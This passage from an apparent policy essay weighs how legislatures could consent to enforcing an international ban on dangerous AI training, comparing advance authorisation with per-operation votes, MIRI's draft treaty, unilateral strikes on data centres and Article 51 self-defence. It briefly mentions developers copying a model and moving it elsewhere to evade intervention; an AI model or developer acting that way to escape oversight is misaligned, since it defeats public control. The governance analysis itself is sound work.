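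### Consent in advance or a vote each time

Legislatures could avoid the 72-hour problem by consenting in advance, as section 6 would have allowed under an Article 43 agreement. Supporters of an AI authority have a good argument for this. A developer that expected months of public debate in parliament might finish training, or copy the model and move it elsewhere, before anyone intervened. The threat of a quick response might also deter a developer from starting.

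Speed is a weaker part of that argument than secrecy, which is harder to reconcile with a public vote. A legislature can vote within seventy-two hours if its leaders want it to, as Uganda's Parliament showed when it approved the Gaza deployment in one sitting. But a rushed vote gives members little real control.

The argument against advance consent is that the legislature would not know whom it had agreed to attack. The same standing authorisation could cover both sending a cyber unit against a poorly defended private company and bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Senator Pepper's distinction between police work and war would be no easier to apply here than it was in 1945.

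MIRI's draft adds another problem because the rules could change after a legislature had approved them. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the computing thresholds immediately for 30 days. The Executive Council could amend the whole agreement by consensus, without the approval of other members. If Norway had agreed to help enforce a ban on training above 10^24 operations, the United States and China could later lower the limit to 10^22, leaving Norway to enforce a much wider ban. In 1994, four German judges were worried about a similar expansion of NATO's tasks.

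The best compromise would probably treat inspectors, sanctions and armed force differently. A legislature could safely consent in advance to lending inspectors, and to sanctions that lapse after a few months unless it renews them. That is roughly what Senator Taft proposed in 1945. For armed force, it could approve named units and let them train with the authority, but keep a vote on each operation, except in real emergencies, when approval would have to be sought afterwards. German law already works much like this.

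Any advance consent to the use of force should at least name the treaty text it covers, limit the size of the force, exclude attacks on certain states and expire on a fixed date. These terms would give an AI authority less certainty than it wanted. But the Security Council has never obtained an Article 43 agreement, so a limited promise that a legislature would approve may be more useful than an unlimited one.

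### Would governments act on their own?

Some writers think that governments would stop a dangerous AI project without waiting for an international body to ask. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will launch cyber or physical attacks on a rival's data centres if they fear it is about to build superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that cyber commands need little encouragement because their job already includes preparing to disrupt rivals' technology.

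If this is right, laws about foreign command would hardly matter, because no state would be lending soldiers. Sections 6 and 7 of the American Act would be irrelevant even if Congress extended them to an AI authority, and Article 25 of Norway's constitution would have little to restrict.

The precedents in MIRI's commentary support the objection, because national governments commanded these operations. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. MIRI's draft assumes that states would act the same way over AI, and would regulate their attacks rather than replace them with an international force. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and could not seek territory or regime change.

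The objection is therefore convincing about who would command an attack, at least where a great power was involved, but it leaves open who must consent to one. A cyber command's mandate to prepare an operation does not by itself permit the command to carry it out. Germany's rule on parliamentary consent applies to national as well as international operations, and Japan's limits on force would still apply if Japanese officers were in charge.

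Even if an AI authority had no troops, a future president might cite its recommendations to help justify using force without congressional approval, as earlier presidents cited Security Council resolutions. To prevent this, Congress could state in the statute approving US membership that no finding or recommendation by the authority authorizes the President to use force.

The draft's legal theory would make that precaution more important. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and holds that the speed of the danger may justify acting before an attack. But Article 51 refers to cases in which an armed attack occurs, and many states reject a wider reading. Members of the treaty could agree not to retaliate against one another, but a country outside it would have made no such promise. If that country treated a strike on its data centre as the start of a war, the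 attacking state could be at war without its legislature having voted.
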